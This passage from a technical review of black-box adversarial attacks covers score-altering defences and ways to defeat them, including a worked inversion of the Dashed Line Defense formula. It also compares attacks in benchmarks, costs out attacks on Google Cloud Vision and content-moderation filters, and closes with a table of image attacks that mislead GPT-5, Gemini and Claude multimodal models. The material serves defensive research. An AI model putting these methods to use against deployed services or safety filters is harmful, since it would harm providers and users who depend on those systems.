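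| Accepting half of worse changes | 32.4% | 56.3% | 76.7% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| Simulated annealing | 61.5% | 58.4% | 68.5% | 62.6% | 66.3% |

DLD has the highest worst-case accuracy, 66.3%, but that figure comes from simulated annealing, a weak attack that left even the undefended model with 61.5% accuracy. The attack's starting temperature was 25, so at first it had a 92% chance (e^(−2/25)) of accepting a change that raised the reported margin by 2. The search was nearly random at that stage and mostly ignored the scores, so it is a poor test of a defence that alters them.

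The formula suggests a much stronger attack, which none of the four tactics uses. Within each interval, the lower line produces only values up to hτ, and the upper line only values from hτ upwards. An attacker who knows τ and h can tell which line applies and solve for the true margin. With τ = 4 and h = 0.3, the dividing value is 1.2. A report of 0.3 is below 1.2, so the true margin is (1.2 − 0.3)/0.3 = 3. A report of 3.3 is above it, so the true margin is (3.3 − 1.2)/0.7 = 3. This attack needs no extra queries, and accuracy should fall to about the level of the undefended model. Keeping τ and h secret might delay an attacker, but they are fixed numbers that leave a regular pattern in the reported values.

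*Dashed Line Defense* also includes a proof for a version that picks a line at random. An attacker who only minimises succeeds with probability at most p^k, even with unlimited queries, where p is the probability of picking the upper line and k is roughly the number of steps needed to cross one interval. With p = 0.5 and 11 steps, the bound is about 0.05%. The proof assumes that the margin starts at τ or higher and that no single step changes it much. These assumptions must often fail in practice, since the ordinary Square Attack fooled RegNet-Y on 23.6% of images.

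### The Gradient Confusion Defense

AAA and DLD change the reported margin without considering how the margin depends on the pixels. The Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD), introduced in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, takes this into account. Let f be the true margin and f̃ the margin that the attacker sees. GCD looks for scores that minimise

∇f(x) · ∇f̃(x)

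while the absolute changes to all the scores add up to no more than ξ. In the two-pixel example, the true gradient is (2, −1). If the attacker saw a gradient of (−2, 1), the product would be −5 and every helpful change would look harmful. If the attacker saw (1, 2), the product would be 0 and following the reported gradient would leave the true margin where it was.

The exact problem is circular because the gradient of f̃ at the solution depends on the solution itself. GCD therefore uses an approximation based on the model's Jacobian, a table showing how each raw score responds to each pixel value. If the optimisation changes the label, GCD then restores the original one. The defender needs full access to the model to compute the Jacobian, and each answer takes about 15% longer.

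The paper set ξ to 0.5, but the measured change in the scores on ImageNet averaged 0.58 and reached 1.25. After the optimisation, the defence rescales the scores to add up to 1 and restores the label, which may explain the excess. AAA changed the scores by 0.28 on average and RND by 0.11.

One of the two theorems supporting the design covers random search. It assumes that both margins are smooth and that the attacker tries normally distributed directions. Under these assumptions, the attacker wrongly accepts or rejects a change with probability at least θ/180° minus a correction, where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The correction grows with the step size and the number of pixel values, so the theorem may guarantee nothing for Square Attack, which takes large steps. In a trace of ten CIFAR-10 images, the angle averaged 25° to 28°. Even without the correction, an angle of 28° guarantees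 an error rate of only about 16%.

The theorem for gradient estimation gives an upper limit on how far the attacker remains from a solution. Raising that limit weakens the guarantee on the attack's performance but does not prove that the attack is slower. *Dashed Line Defense* makes the same objection to the theory behind RND.

The experimental results are stronger. These are success rates on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries:

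| Defence | Bandits | Square Attack | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| RND, ν = 0.01 | 41.5% | 80.5% | 66.5% |
| Random scaling | 25.1% | 47.3% | 21.1% |
| AAA-sine | 38.1% | 43.4% | 32.1% |
| GCD | 28.1% | 30.7% | 14.5% |

When Square Attack succeeded against GCD, it took 11 queries on average, compared with 112 against the undefended model. The attack seems to either succeed almost immediately against GCD or get stuck.

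GCD's lead is smaller on ImageNet. GCD was the best defence of a ResNet-50 against Bandits and SignHunter, but AAA-sine was better against Square Attack. On a vision transformer, Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of images with GCD and 26.7% with AAA-sine.

The adaptive tests on that transformer used ten-fold averaging, which succeeded against GCD on 24.0% of images, and the Pendulum attack, which succeeded on 30.1%. Both did worse than the ordinary Square Attack, which succeeded on 33.8%, so neither was much of an adaptation to GCD. GCD gives the same answer each time a query is repeated, so averaging ten answers wastes nine queries, and Pendulum was designed for AAA. Pendulum raised the success rate against AAA-sine to 40.5%, so GCD was still the stronger defence in the worst case, but its worst-case figure is 33.8%, not the 30.1% that the paper reports.

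### The black-box counterpart of gradient masking

These defences hide adversarial examples from an attacker who follows scores, as gradient masking does from one who follows gradients, but they don't remove them. Random scaling, DLD and GCD return the same label as the undefended model for every image, and AAA almost always does. A label-only attack therefore works as well on the defended model as on the undefended one.

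Ignoring the scores would probably work far better against DLD than any of the four tactics tested, though the evidence comes from different models. With the same ℓ∞ budget, the label-only attack ADBA-md, described earlier, fooled four undefended ImageNet models on almost every image. Even on the hardest model, it averaged 686 queries, so at most 27% of its successful attacks there can have taken more than 2,500, the limit in the DLD experiments.

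In their own tests, Chen and colleagues ran a label-only attack called RamBo on an undefended CIFAR-10 model for 2,500 queries. Accuracy was still 94.1% with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, but fell to 10.4% with a budget of 2.5. At the larger budget, the same model with AAA kept 63.5% accuracy under Square Attack. Because AAA is weak against label-only attacks, that figure is a poor guide to how the defended model would fare against an attacker who can use either method.

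Transfer attacks also remain a threat, since they need only one query to check the result. QueryNet, which trains substitute models on the target's outputs, reduced the accuracy of a model defended by AAA to 49.6%, whereas Square Attack reduced it to 80.6%.

Noise added to inputs or hidden layers is a partial exception because it sometimes changes the label. Nguyen and colleagues show that a label-only attacker may then misjudge whether the boundary is nearer in a new direction. The attacker can still repeat the query and take the most common label.

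The comparison with gradient masking is unfair in one respect. The ICLR 2018 defences were presented as robust to white-box attacks, whereas the designers of AAA and random scaling say openly that their methods do not stop label-only attacks. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that AAA would raise a model's AutoAttack score "in an undesirable manner", though this would still mislead a reader who sees only the score.

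### Are extra queries protection enough?

Defenders reply that a real attacker has a limited budget, so slowing an attack is itself protection. Chen and colleagues add that an attacker does not know which defence a service uses and must use queries and effort to find out. The extra queries also give a detector more data for recognising the attack.

This is a reasonable argument for a modest benefit. Forcing an attacker to rely on labels can make an untargeted attack need roughly nine times as many queries, going by the earlier comparison of Square Attack with ADBA-md. But the provider could achieve the same by returning only labels, and a defence that preserves labels can't do better than that against an attacker who can ignore the scores. Its advantage is that honest users still receive confidence scores, which only helps them if the altered scores are still useful.

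Calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, is one measure of how useful the returned scores are. If a model is right on 80% of the images it classifies with 90% confidence, the gap for that group is 10 points. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Dashtbani and colleagues measured a calibration error of 2.7% with no defence, 2.2% with AAA-sine, 4.0% with random scaling and 4.5% with RND at ν = 0.02. AAA's improvement probably comes from its confidence target, which uses a standard calibration method that a provider could also apply without AAA.

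An average can hide large errors on single images. In a two-class model with the published DLD settings (τ = 6, h = 0.3), a true margin of 5.90 means 99.7% confidence, but it falls on the lower line, so the user sees a margin of 0.03 and a confidence of 51%. An almost identical photograph with a margin of 5.85 falls on the upper line and gets 99.7%. A hospital that sends uncertain cases to a doctor would send the first photograph but not the second. Neither the DLD paper nor the GCD paper reports calibration error.

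Outside researchers have tested only some of these defences. Two outside groups have attacked AAA-sine, and both found it much weaker than first reported. The published tests of DLD and GCD come from their own designers, and nobody has compared the two. DLD's designers tested it only against variants of Square Attack, with one run per experiment. AmirMahdi Sadeghzadeh is an author of both the GCD paper and the paper that introduced random scaling and Pendulum, so GCD's adaptive tests are not independent either. An outside evaluation would need to recover DLD's true margins from its formula, design an attack specifically for GCD, and run label-only and transfer attacks on both with the same images and budgets.

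## Benchmark results across datasets and models

Most of the results so far come from papers that chose their own models, images and budgets. Large benchmarks keep these choices fixed, which shows more clearly how much an attack's success rate depends on the target model. The same attack can succeed on nearly every image against one model and on almost none against another with the same architecture.

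### BlackboxBench

*BlackboxBench* contains 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks published between 2017 and 2023. It breaks the attacks into interchangeable steps, such as choosing a starting image, proposing a change and deciding whether to keep it. The benchmark covers 14,950 evaluations on CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, where each evaluation runs one attack on one dataset against one target model, with a stated goal and norm.

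Untargeted query attacks can use up to 10,000 queries per image. Targeted attacks can use up to 100,000, because most of them failed on every image at the lower limit. The ℓ∞ budget is 0.03, just under 8/255.

For query attacks, the ImageNet subset has one image from each of the 1,000 classes. To check whether one image per class was enough, the developers drew five such subsets at random. Success rates and query counts varied little between subsets, and the ranking of the attacks stayed the same, although results for single images varied widely.

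The leading query attacks all use substitute models. CISA ranked first among label-only attacks, and MCG, PRGF, BASES and CG-Attack led the score-based ones. Their lead reflects the extra models as well as the attack method. Suya and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every attack the same substitutes. Among score-based attacks without substitutes, Square Attack and SignHunter needed the fewest queries to reach high success rates.

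The perturbation budget changes these comparisons. In untargeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50, no score-based attack fooled more than 31% of the images at ε = 1/255. MCG and Square Attack both reached 31%, so MCG's substitutes gave it no visible advantage at that budget. At ε = 32/255, NES succeeded on 79% of the images and every other attack succeeded on 100%.

Some transfer attacks need a large perturbation budget because they try to replace the features that identify an object. In the paper's example, a photograph of a dam, the LGV attack changed the label to "groyne", a similar structure, at ε = 0.01, while four feature-replacing attacks left the label unchanged. With larger budgets, one of the four, IAA, changed it to "jellyfish" and then to "bubble".

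On CIFAR-10, the BlackboxBench leaderboard includes two wide residual networks with the same architecture, WRN-28-10, only one of them adversarially trained. These are the success rates of transfer attacks from a ResNet-50 substitute, in one of the benchmark's four combinations of goal and norm:

| Attack | VGG-19 | WRN-28-10 | PyramidNet | WRN-28-10, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
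| I-FGSM | 14.2% | 29.9% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| PI-FGSM | 53.0% | 76.6% | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| GhostNet | 70.2% | 92.1% | 37.8% | 4.8% |
| LGV | 87.6% | 97.4% | 61.9% | 5.0% |
| Bayesian attack | 87.6% | 98.0% | 64.4% | 5.1% |

I-FGSM applies the fast gradient sign method in many small steps. The other attacks came later and try to make its perturbations transfer better. They all more than doubled I-FGSM's success rate against the ordinary WRN-28-10 but raised it by less than one percentage point against the adversarially trained one. In another of the four combinations, which used a VGG-19 substitute, every attack had a success rate between 31.9% and 33.8% against the adversarially trained model. Success against adversarially trained models therefore depended on the conditions but hardly on the choice of attack.

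### Which architectures take more queries

For most query attacks in the untargeted ℓ∞ setting on ImageNet, the recent convolutional network ConvNeXt and the transformer ViT-B/16 were harder to fool than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Inception-v3 was as hard to fool as the newer models for some attacks, including Bandits and Sign-OPT.

The paper attributes this to the shape of the decision boundaries. It plots the predicted class across flat slices through the space of images, each passing through three photographs. On ResNet-50 and VGG-19, the slices break up into many small regions, so an image is often close to a region of another class. The newer models have larger, unbroken regions. This explanation is plausible, but the published comparison shows only three photographs.

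The measure of difficulty is also flawed. It divides the mean number of queries in successful attacks by the success rate, so it omits the queries that failed attacks use. The earlier comparison of two attacks showed that this omission can reverse a ranking.

The newer architectures do not protect against an attacker who has the model. *BlackboxBench* used each of twelve models as both substitute and target, and none resisted the attack, whether transformer or convolutional network. An ordinary transformer still has adversarial examples, though they may be harder to find.

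The same experiment tested all 144 pairs of substitute and target models from two convolutional families, ResNet and ConvNeXt, and two transformer families, ViT and Swin. Attacks transferred well within each family. ConvNeXt and Swin were also often vulnerable to each other's adversarial examples, so the results did not divide neatly between convolutional networks and transformers.

*BlackboxBench* proposes a better predictor of transfer rates, called adversarial divergence. It trains a generative model for each classifier to describe the perturbations that fool that classifier, then measures how much the descriptions for two classifiers differ. Pairs of classifiers with low divergence had high transfer rates. This predictor would be hard for an attacker to use, because describing the perturbations that fool the target takes many queries.

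### Images far from the boundary

Some images resist almost every attack. *BlackboxBench* ran all its query attacks on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs and sorted the photographs by the number of queries they took. On the hardest images, every method either failed or needed a very large number of queries. Plots of the decision boundary showed that these images lay far from it, while easy images were close to it or surrounded by several other classes.

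This is partly true by definition, since a larger distance to the boundary requires a larger change. The more useful result is that the same images are hard for methods as different as random search and gradient estimation. An average over a test set therefore combines many attacks that succeed after few queries with a few attempts that use very many, and raising the query limit mostly affects the second group.

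Distance to the boundary is only part of the explanation. *BlackboxBench* also compared NES with the white-box attack PGD on easy, medium and hard images. PGD can succeed on an image where NES fails because PGD computes the direction to the boundary, while NES has to estimate it.

### RobustBench and the differences between datasets

RobustBench, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues presented in 2021, ranks defended models mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack, with a separate list for each dataset and norm. Djilani and colleagues recorded the ImageNet rankings when they chose their test models. A Swin-L transformer led with 59.56% accuracy, followed by an ensemble of two models with 58.50% and a ConvNeXt-L with 58.48%. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 2020 was 18th, with 34.96%.

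*BlackboxBench* lists 60.75% and 62.80% as the accuracies of two adversarially trained WRN-28-10 networks on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. These are probably robust accuracies, because a third network with the same architecture and training budget has an accuracy of 89.69% on unaltered images.

A robust accuracy of about 60% means different things on the two datasets, because the tests differ in several ways:

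| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ budget | 8/255 | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Values per image | 3,072 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| ℓ2 length of the largest allowed change | 1.74 | 1.74 | 6.09 |
| Classes | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy from guessing | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |

The ImageNet budget allows half as much change to each value, but there are 49 times as many values, so the total change can be 3.5 times as long. *BlackboxBench* resized ImageNet photographs to between 32 and 400 pixels on a side and found that attacks succeeded less often on the smaller ones. Its explanation is that an attacker with fewer values to change must usually move the image further to reach the decision boundary.

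The number of classes affects benchmark results because an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. ImageNet has many similar classes, such as "dam" and "groyne", and confusing them counts as much as mistaking a dam for a bubble. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong labels for each image, and most are very different from the right one. More classes also make the original task harder, which limits robust accuracy before any attack begins. The ordinary ResNet-50 in *BlackboxBench* is 95.30% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 76.15% on ImageNet.

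CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 have the same image size and budget, so comparing their lists comes closest to isolating the effect of the number of classes. The comparison is still imperfect because CIFAR-100 has only a tenth as many training images per class.

### Black-box attacks on robust models

Djilani and colleagues argue that researchers have mostly tested black-box attacks on weak targets with large budgets. In *RobustBlack*, they ran 13 attacks on ImageNet at ε = 4/255, using 5,000 images. The first experiment compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. These are the success rates of four of the strongest attacks:

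| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| LGV (transfer) | 90.1% | 2.9% |
| TREMBA (substitutes and queries) | 89.6% | 3.6% |
| BASES (substitutes and queries) | 81.1% | 2.8% |
| Square Attack (queries only) | 79.0% | 16.1% |

TREMBA uses its substitutes to learn a compact code for perturbations, then searches over that code by querying the target. The paper's introduction reports a larger drop for LGV, from 87.39% to 2.17%, against a 2020 defence by Salman and colleagues, but its detailed results for three models with that defence range from 2.27% to 2.92%.

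More computation raised success rates only slightly. With five times as many steps, LGV's success rate on the robust model rose from 15.16% to 16.39%. These rates are well above those in the table, so this test probably used a larger ε. Doubling the number of queries raised TREMBA's success rate from 32.67% to 37.79%.

*BlackboxBench* reports much better results for some attacks. In targeted ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet, the label-only attacks RayS and SignFlip succeeded on more than 70% of images against every defence tested, including adversarial training. MCG's success rate against the defences was only 10% to 15% lower than on an undefended ResNet-50. Yet Djilani and colleagues found that SignFlip succeeded on just 4.29% of images against their adversarially trained ResNet-50, even though their attacks were untargeted, which should be easier.

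Part of the gap must come from differences in test conditions. *BlackboxBench* allowed almost twice the perturbation that *RobustBlack* did, and up to 100,000 queries. One of its defended models was also trained with a fast form of adversarial training at a budget of only 1/255, far below the 0.03 allowed to the attacks. These differences may not explain the whole gap, and nobody has run both protocols on the same models. The *RobustBlack* results are easier to interpret because each of its targets has a known accuracy under AutoAttack.

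*BlackboxBench* also compares kinds of defence. Adversarial training lowered attack success rates, while random noise mostly raised the number of queries. The paper calls AAA, which alters the returned scores, an "ideal lightweight defense method", but did not test it against attacks designed to get around it. Later attacks of that kind greatly weakened AAA, as described in the previous section.

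### Does white-box robustness predict black-box robustness?

Djilani and colleagues conclude that white-box robustness can serve as a proxy for black-box robustness. They tested 14 attacks on nine models from the RobustBench list. The table shows seven of these models, with accuracy under AutoAttack followed by the success rates of three black-box attacks:

| Model | Robust accuracy | Square Attack | BASES | LGV |
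|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 25.32% | 20.58% | 2.36% | 2.27% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.96% | 16.05% | 2.83% | 2.92% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 38.14% | 15.09% | 2.35% | 2.58% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 55.82% | 8.90% | 1.38% | 0.92% |
| Swin-B | 56.16% | 8.71% | 0.96% | 0.91% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 58.48% | 8.56% | 1.16% | 1.07% |
| Swin-L | 59.56% | 8.65% | 1.26% | 1.03% |

The first three models had standard adversarial training. The other four combined it with extensive pretraining, heavy data augmentation and weight averaging.

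White-box robustness clearly separates the four newer models from the three older ones, and each newer model resisted all three attacks better than every older one. Within each group, white-box robustness is a poor predictor of resistance to transfer attacks. In six of the nine pairs of models from the same group, LGV did better against the model with higher white-box robustness. Most of these differences are small enough to be sampling error. A developer choosing between two models with robust accuracies of 56% and 59% therefore learns almost nothing about which will better resist a transfer attack.

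Square Attack follows the ranking more closely, with only one of the 21 pairs out of order. But the two measures are not independent, because AutoAttack includes Square Attack and counts its successes against the model's robust accuracy.

The second-ranked model, the ensemble, is the clearest exception. AutoAttack fooled it on a smaller share of images (25.48%) than any other model tested, yet several transfer attacks and BASES succeeded more often against it than against the older adversarially trained models. The ensemble combines a robust model with an ordinary one, and Djilani and colleagues suggest that the ordinary one shares weaknesses with the ordinary substitute models that most attackers use.

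The prediction also holds only if gradient masking has not inflated the white-box accuracy. A model's true robust accuracy can't be higher than its accuracy under any black-box attack with the same perturbation budget. But a leaderboard lists only accuracy under AutoAttack, which may be far above the true value if the model's gradients are masked.

Including Square Attack in AutoAttack reduces the risk of overestimating robustness because, as Andriushchenko and colleagues point out, Square Attack does not rely on local gradients. Some risk remains, since randomness in a model can also make Square Attack fail. Boytsov and colleagues built a randomized ensemble that withstood AutoAttack but not adversarial examples computed without the ensemble's denoisers. A black-box attacker might be able to produce such examples by using similar classifiers as substitutes.

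All seven models in the table are robust because of adversarial training, which rarely relies on masked gradients. The experiment therefore supports using white-box robustness as a rough guide for adversarially trained models, but it doesn't include defences that are prone to gradient masking.

### Robust models as substitutes

The low transfer rates in the table also depend on the attacker's choice of substitute. All the substitutes in those experiments were ordinary models. When Djilani and colleagues used adversarially trained substitutes instead, success rates against robust targets rose by about 6.5 percentage points on average (the paper gives both 6.49 and 6.42). Against Swin-L, the success rate of an attack called GHOST rose from 0.53% to 8.16%, and that of BASES rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. Square Attack, previously the strongest attack on that model, had a success rate of 8.65%.

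Against an ordinary ResNet-50, the same change lowered success by 35.19 points on average:

| Attack | Ordinary substitutes | Robust substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| GHOST | 49.36% | 17.95% |
| BASES | 81.08% | 17.94% |
| TREMBA | 89.56% | 67.54% |
| LGV | 87.39% | 81.34% |

An attacker who doesn't know whether the target is robust, and can run BASES only once, must therefore choose between ordinary and robust substitutes. If the target is either the ordinary ResNet-50 or the robust Swin-L, and p is the probability that it is the Swin-L, the expected success rate in percent is 81.08·(1 − p) + 1.26·p with ordinary substitutes and 17.94·(1 − p) + 12.55·p with robust ones. The two rates are equal at p ≈ 0.85, so robust substitutes are better only when p is higher. An attacker who can run BASES twice can try both.

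Two measurements help explain why a substitute's robustness needs to match the target's. Djilani and colleagues compared gradients on 1,000 images and found that those of robust targets were closer in direction to those of robust substitutes, even when the architectures were very different. *BlackboxBench* examined which spatial frequencies affect a model's predictions, from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail. Adversarially trained models depended mainly on frequencies that ordinary models ignored, so a perturbation aimed at one kind of model largely missed the frequencies the other kind used. In one of its tests, the best substitute for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was an adversarially trained ConvNeXt, not an ordinary ResNet-50.

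Publishing a robust model also gives attackers a better substitute model. Djilani and colleagues found that none of the papers behind the top 20 defences on the ImageNet list had considered how the design might help black-box attacks. The gain for attackers is still limited, since even the improved BASES failed on more than 87% of images against Swin-L. Brau and colleagues likewise criticize earlier tests of ensemble attacks for leaving out robust targets.

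### Beyond the standard datasets

Neither *BlackboxBench* nor *RobustBlack* tests attacks on medical images, faces or traffic signs. Researchers have studied some of these separately. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues (2022), for example, used Square Attack and other methods against convolutional networks and transformers that classify pathology images, and also tested adversarial training. Such studies use their own data and models, so their success rates can't be added to the benchmark tables.

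Transfer results depend heavily on which models the attacker can download. Good substitutes for ImageNet targets are easy to find because dozens of public models were trained on the same photographs. A hospital's classifier, however, may have been trained on private scans, and the experiment by Tashiro and colleagues showed that substitutes trained on unrelated classes are less useful. High transfer rates on ImageNet therefore probably overstate the danger to models trained on private data. Query attacks that work without substitutes don't have this limitation.

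The difference between targeted and untargeted attacks depends on the task. On ImageNet, a targeted attack must produce one chosen label out of 999 wrong ones. A face-recognition tool that answers only "match" or "mismatch" has a single wrong answer for each pair of photographs, so the two goals are the same. The German traffic-sign dataset has 43 classes, and making a model mistake one speed limit for another may be easier than making it mistake a stop sign for a speed limit. An average success rate does not show which of these errors the attack caused.

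Each kind of image needs its own perturbation budget. An ℓ∞ change of 0.25 leaves a handwritten digit readable but would badly damage most photographs. In a medical scan, a faint difference in brightness may be the evidence for a diagnosis, so even a change of 8/255 might alter the correct answer. Someone who knows the images has to check that the budget preserves the correct answer before the success rate can be interpreted.

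White-box robustness needs the same kind of check before anyone uses it as a guide in a new field. Some of the ballot classifiers that Mahmood and colleagues tested had masked gradients even without a defence, so a standard gradient attack would have made them look robust.

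## Attacks on deployed vision services

An attacker gets less information from a commercial vision service than from a benchmark model. A researcher attacking an ImageNet network usually knows its 1,000 classes and sends pixel values straight to it. Ilyas and colleagues report that Google Cloud Vision, a service that labels the contents of photographs, has thousands of labels but no public list of them all. Each response contains scores for a varying number of labels, up to ten.

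The service also resizes each image by a method the attacker doesn't know before classifying it, and the provider can retrain the model at any time without notice. Rate limits slow the attacker further. At one query per second, the label-only attack from 2018 that took a median of 2.7 million queries would run for 31 days.

*Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2019) tested five companies' filters for pornographic, violent or political images. Google's filter returned only a verbal rating such as "possible" or "likely", so an attacker could see no progress until the rating changed. Per 1,000 queries, Baidu charged $0.17, Alibaba $0.27, Amazon and Microsoft $1.00 each, and Google $1.50, but the free allowances covered the whole study.

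### Google Cloud Vision from 2018 to 2022

In 2016, Papernot and colleagues attacked models hosted by Google and Amazon. Those services trained models on data the customer uploaded, while Google trained Cloud Vision on its own data. In their 2018 paper, Ilyas and colleagues made Cloud Vision label a photograph of two skiers as a dog. They started from a picture of a dog and altered it until it was within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 of the skiers' photograph, which means that no pixel value differed by more than about 25 on the 0–255 scale.

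In *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient*, Juuti, Atli and Asokan (2019) found in March 2019 that the example no longer fooled the service, which Google had since retrained. They estimated that making the example had taken about 20,000 queries. Their own attack, PRISM, computes its gradients on about ten public ImageNet models and queries the target only to check the result. With the same photograph and budget, PRISM made the service return a label for dog-like mammals after about 500 queries.

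The service also became harder to fool during the study. In January 2019, the attack needed about 400 queries with a budget of 0.05. By May, it needed about 500 with a budget of 0.1. This comparison comes from a single photograph, so the size of the change is uncertain, but success rates against a live service should be reported with the date of the test.

Later experiments used more images. Li, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack*, searched only among smooth, low-frequency changes and favoured those that had helped earlier. They succeeded on 84% of 50 images, averaging 314 queries per success. In 2022, Cai and colleagues ran BASES, which adjusts the weights of 20 substitute models, and succeeded on 91% of 100 images with 2.9 queries per image.

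### What "fooling" meant, and what it cost

The four experiments counted different things as success. The prices below apply Google's rate of $1.50 per 1,000 queries, which dates from 2019 and 2020, to all of them:

| Experiment | Condition for success | ℓ∞ budget | Queries per image | Price per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | "dog" ranked first | 25.5/255 | about 20,000 | $30 |
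| Juuti and colleagues, 2019 | a dog-like mammal | 25.5/255 | about 500 | $0.75 |
| Li and colleagues, 2020 | top three labels removed | 16/255 | 314 | $0.47 |
| Cai and colleagues, 2022 | top label changed | 12/255 | 2.9 | $0.004 |

Juuti and colleagues give slightly lower costs for the first two, $26 and $0.60.

The condition in the last row is easy to meet, and an attack that meets it may do little harm. If the service returns "dog, mammal, pet" for the original image and "mammal, dog, pet" for the altered one, the attack has succeeded, although every label is still correct. A search of a photo library that indexes all ten labels would still find the picture. Requiring the attack to remove the top three labels is a stricter test. In one example from the 2020 experiment, the service no longer returned any label related to pandas for a picture of a panda. The skiers' picture gained a false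 label, but "snow", "winter" and "ice" remained.

The fall from 20,000 queries to 2.9 therefore overstates the progress, because the goal changed from forcing a chosen label to forcing any change of label. The attacks in the first two rows are more comparable, since they used the same photograph and nearly the same target. The number of queries fell by a factor of 40 between them.

Query fees also leave out the attacker's own computing, which for BASES took nearly a minute on a graphics card per image. They leave out failed attacks too, because the average of 314 queries covers only successes. If each failed attack used 2,000 queries, the limit in the same paper's ImageNet tests, the price per fooled image would be about $1.04.

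### When some queries cost more than others

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that an attacker loses more from queries the service flags as bad than from other queries. For example, if a filter for violent images flags too many uploads from one account, the provider may suspend the account, and the attacker has to open a new one.

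An attack that needs fewer queries can cost more if more of them are flagged. Suppose a flagged upload costs the attacker $1 in lost accounts and any other upload costs $0.0015. Square Attack would start from the forbidden picture, so the filter would flag every query until the attack succeeded. If it needed 73 queries, it would cost about $72. An attack that started from a permitted picture and needed 2,000 queries, only 20 of them flagged, would cost about $23.

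Label-only attacks can start from a permitted picture, but many then test random points near the decision boundary, where roughly half may be flagged. A transfer attack that succeeds on its first query produces no flagged queries. This difference matters less for a general labelling service such as Cloud Vision, where neither "dog" nor "snow" is a suspicious answer.

### Resizing and compression

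Suppose a service shrinks a 1,000 × 1,000 pixel photograph to 224 × 224 by keeping about one pixel in 20. An attack that tests one pixel at a time would waste about 95% of its tests on pixels that the model never receives. If the service averages neighbouring pixels instead, every pixel affects the model's input, but averaging reduces a change to a single pixel to about a twentieth of its size.

Many papers on transfer attacks avoided this problem by sending the altered images directly to the target network. When *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* restored each target's normal resizing and cropping, the attacks succeeded less often. Resizing may also have weakened the targeted examples that Juuti and colleagues made with their ensemble. On the first query, these examples fooled three networks 47% to 58% of the time but Inception-v3 only 12%.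 Juuti and colleagues attribute the gap to the resizing from 224 to 299 pixels that Inception-v3 requires. However, their ensemble also contained close relatives of the other three networks and none of Inception-v3, which could explain much of the gap.

Compression and blurring can remove fine perturbations. *MissClick* (2026) presents an attack on models that find the right place to click on a screen. JPEG compression or a slight blur cut its untargeted success rate on one model from 75% to below 21%, and its targeted success rate to below 5%. The attack was not designed to withstand either step. The adaptive attacks on JPEG defences described earlier suggest that much of this protection would disappear against an attacker who expected these steps.

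Query attacks partly adapt to a service's own processing, because every answer from the service already reflects it. Later processing can still disrupt them, for example when the attacker posts the finished image on a website that compresses it again.

### How visible the changes are

Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, tested whether finished adversarial images survive compression and escape notice. They compared three older score-based attacks with their own, ECLIPSE, which blurs its gradient estimates to produce smoother perturbations. Each attack tried to make a classifier label pictures of cats as dogs. The first two columns show how many images kept most of their "dog" score after JPEG compression:

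| Attack | Lost less than 0.05 | Lost less than 0.3 | Detector's AUC | Looked unaltered or only slightly altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 19% | 89% | 0.50 | 63% |
| Square Attack | 15% | 27% | 0.96 | 9% |
| SimBA, single pixels | 2% | 4% | 0.63 | 27% |
| SimBA, cosine waves | 1% | 5% | 0.73 | 82% |

The detector examined each image's spatial frequencies. An AUC of 0.5 means the detector did no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means it separated altered from unaltered images perfectly.

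The last column comes from a survey of 127 people, who rated how altered each picture looked. More than half of the ratings for Square Attack were "very much visible". The perturbation budget in the survey was 0.05, the same as in many of the ImageNet experiments described earlier, so an attack that needs few queries at that budget can still make visible changes. The participants were looking for alterations, though, so an ordinary viewer might overlook more. Participants who had never heard of adversarial examples gave higher ratings even to unaltered pictures.

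ECLIPSE has the best balance of the four, but its compression result is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. After compression, 89% of the images lost less than 0.3 of their score, but the conclusion presents this figure as the share that still fooled the classifier. ECLIPSE stops as soon as the score for "dog" passes 0.5, so an image could lose 0.25 and no longer count as a dog. ECLIPSE also needed a median of 8,125 queries, which would cost about $12 at Google's old price.

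### Multimodal models behind an API

A multimodal language model takes an image and a question and answers in ordinary text. An attacker who reaches it through an API, the interface that lets a program send it requests, may get neither scores nor a fixed set of labels. In Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, an attack succeeds if the model's description of the altered image resembles its description of a chosen target image. They tested three commercial models on 100 pairs of images with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255:

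| Attack | Queries to the target | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM, query version | about 800 | 3% | 2% | 0% |
| M-Attack | 0 | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| FOA-Attack | 0 | 92% | 84% | 20% |
| VISTA-Proxy | 0 | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| VISTA-Victim | 121 | 97% | 85% | 70% |

With 61 to 241 queries, the query version of AttackVLM never succeeded on more than 2% of the pairs. The other four attacks compute their perturbations on a group of public image models.

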